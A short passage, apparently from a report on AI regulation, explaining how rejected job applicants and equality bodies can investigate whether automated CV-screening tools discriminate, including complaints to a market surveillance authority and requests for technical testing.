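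Global Witness could study the adverts because Facebook shows advertisers how their audience divides by sex. Nobody outside the provider and the employer has such figures for a CV tool. A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision, but an explanation of one decision can't reveal a pattern. Equality bodies can learn more because they can obtain the provider's documentation, though since the 2026 amendment they do so through the authority. If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test, which it must do within a reasonable time.
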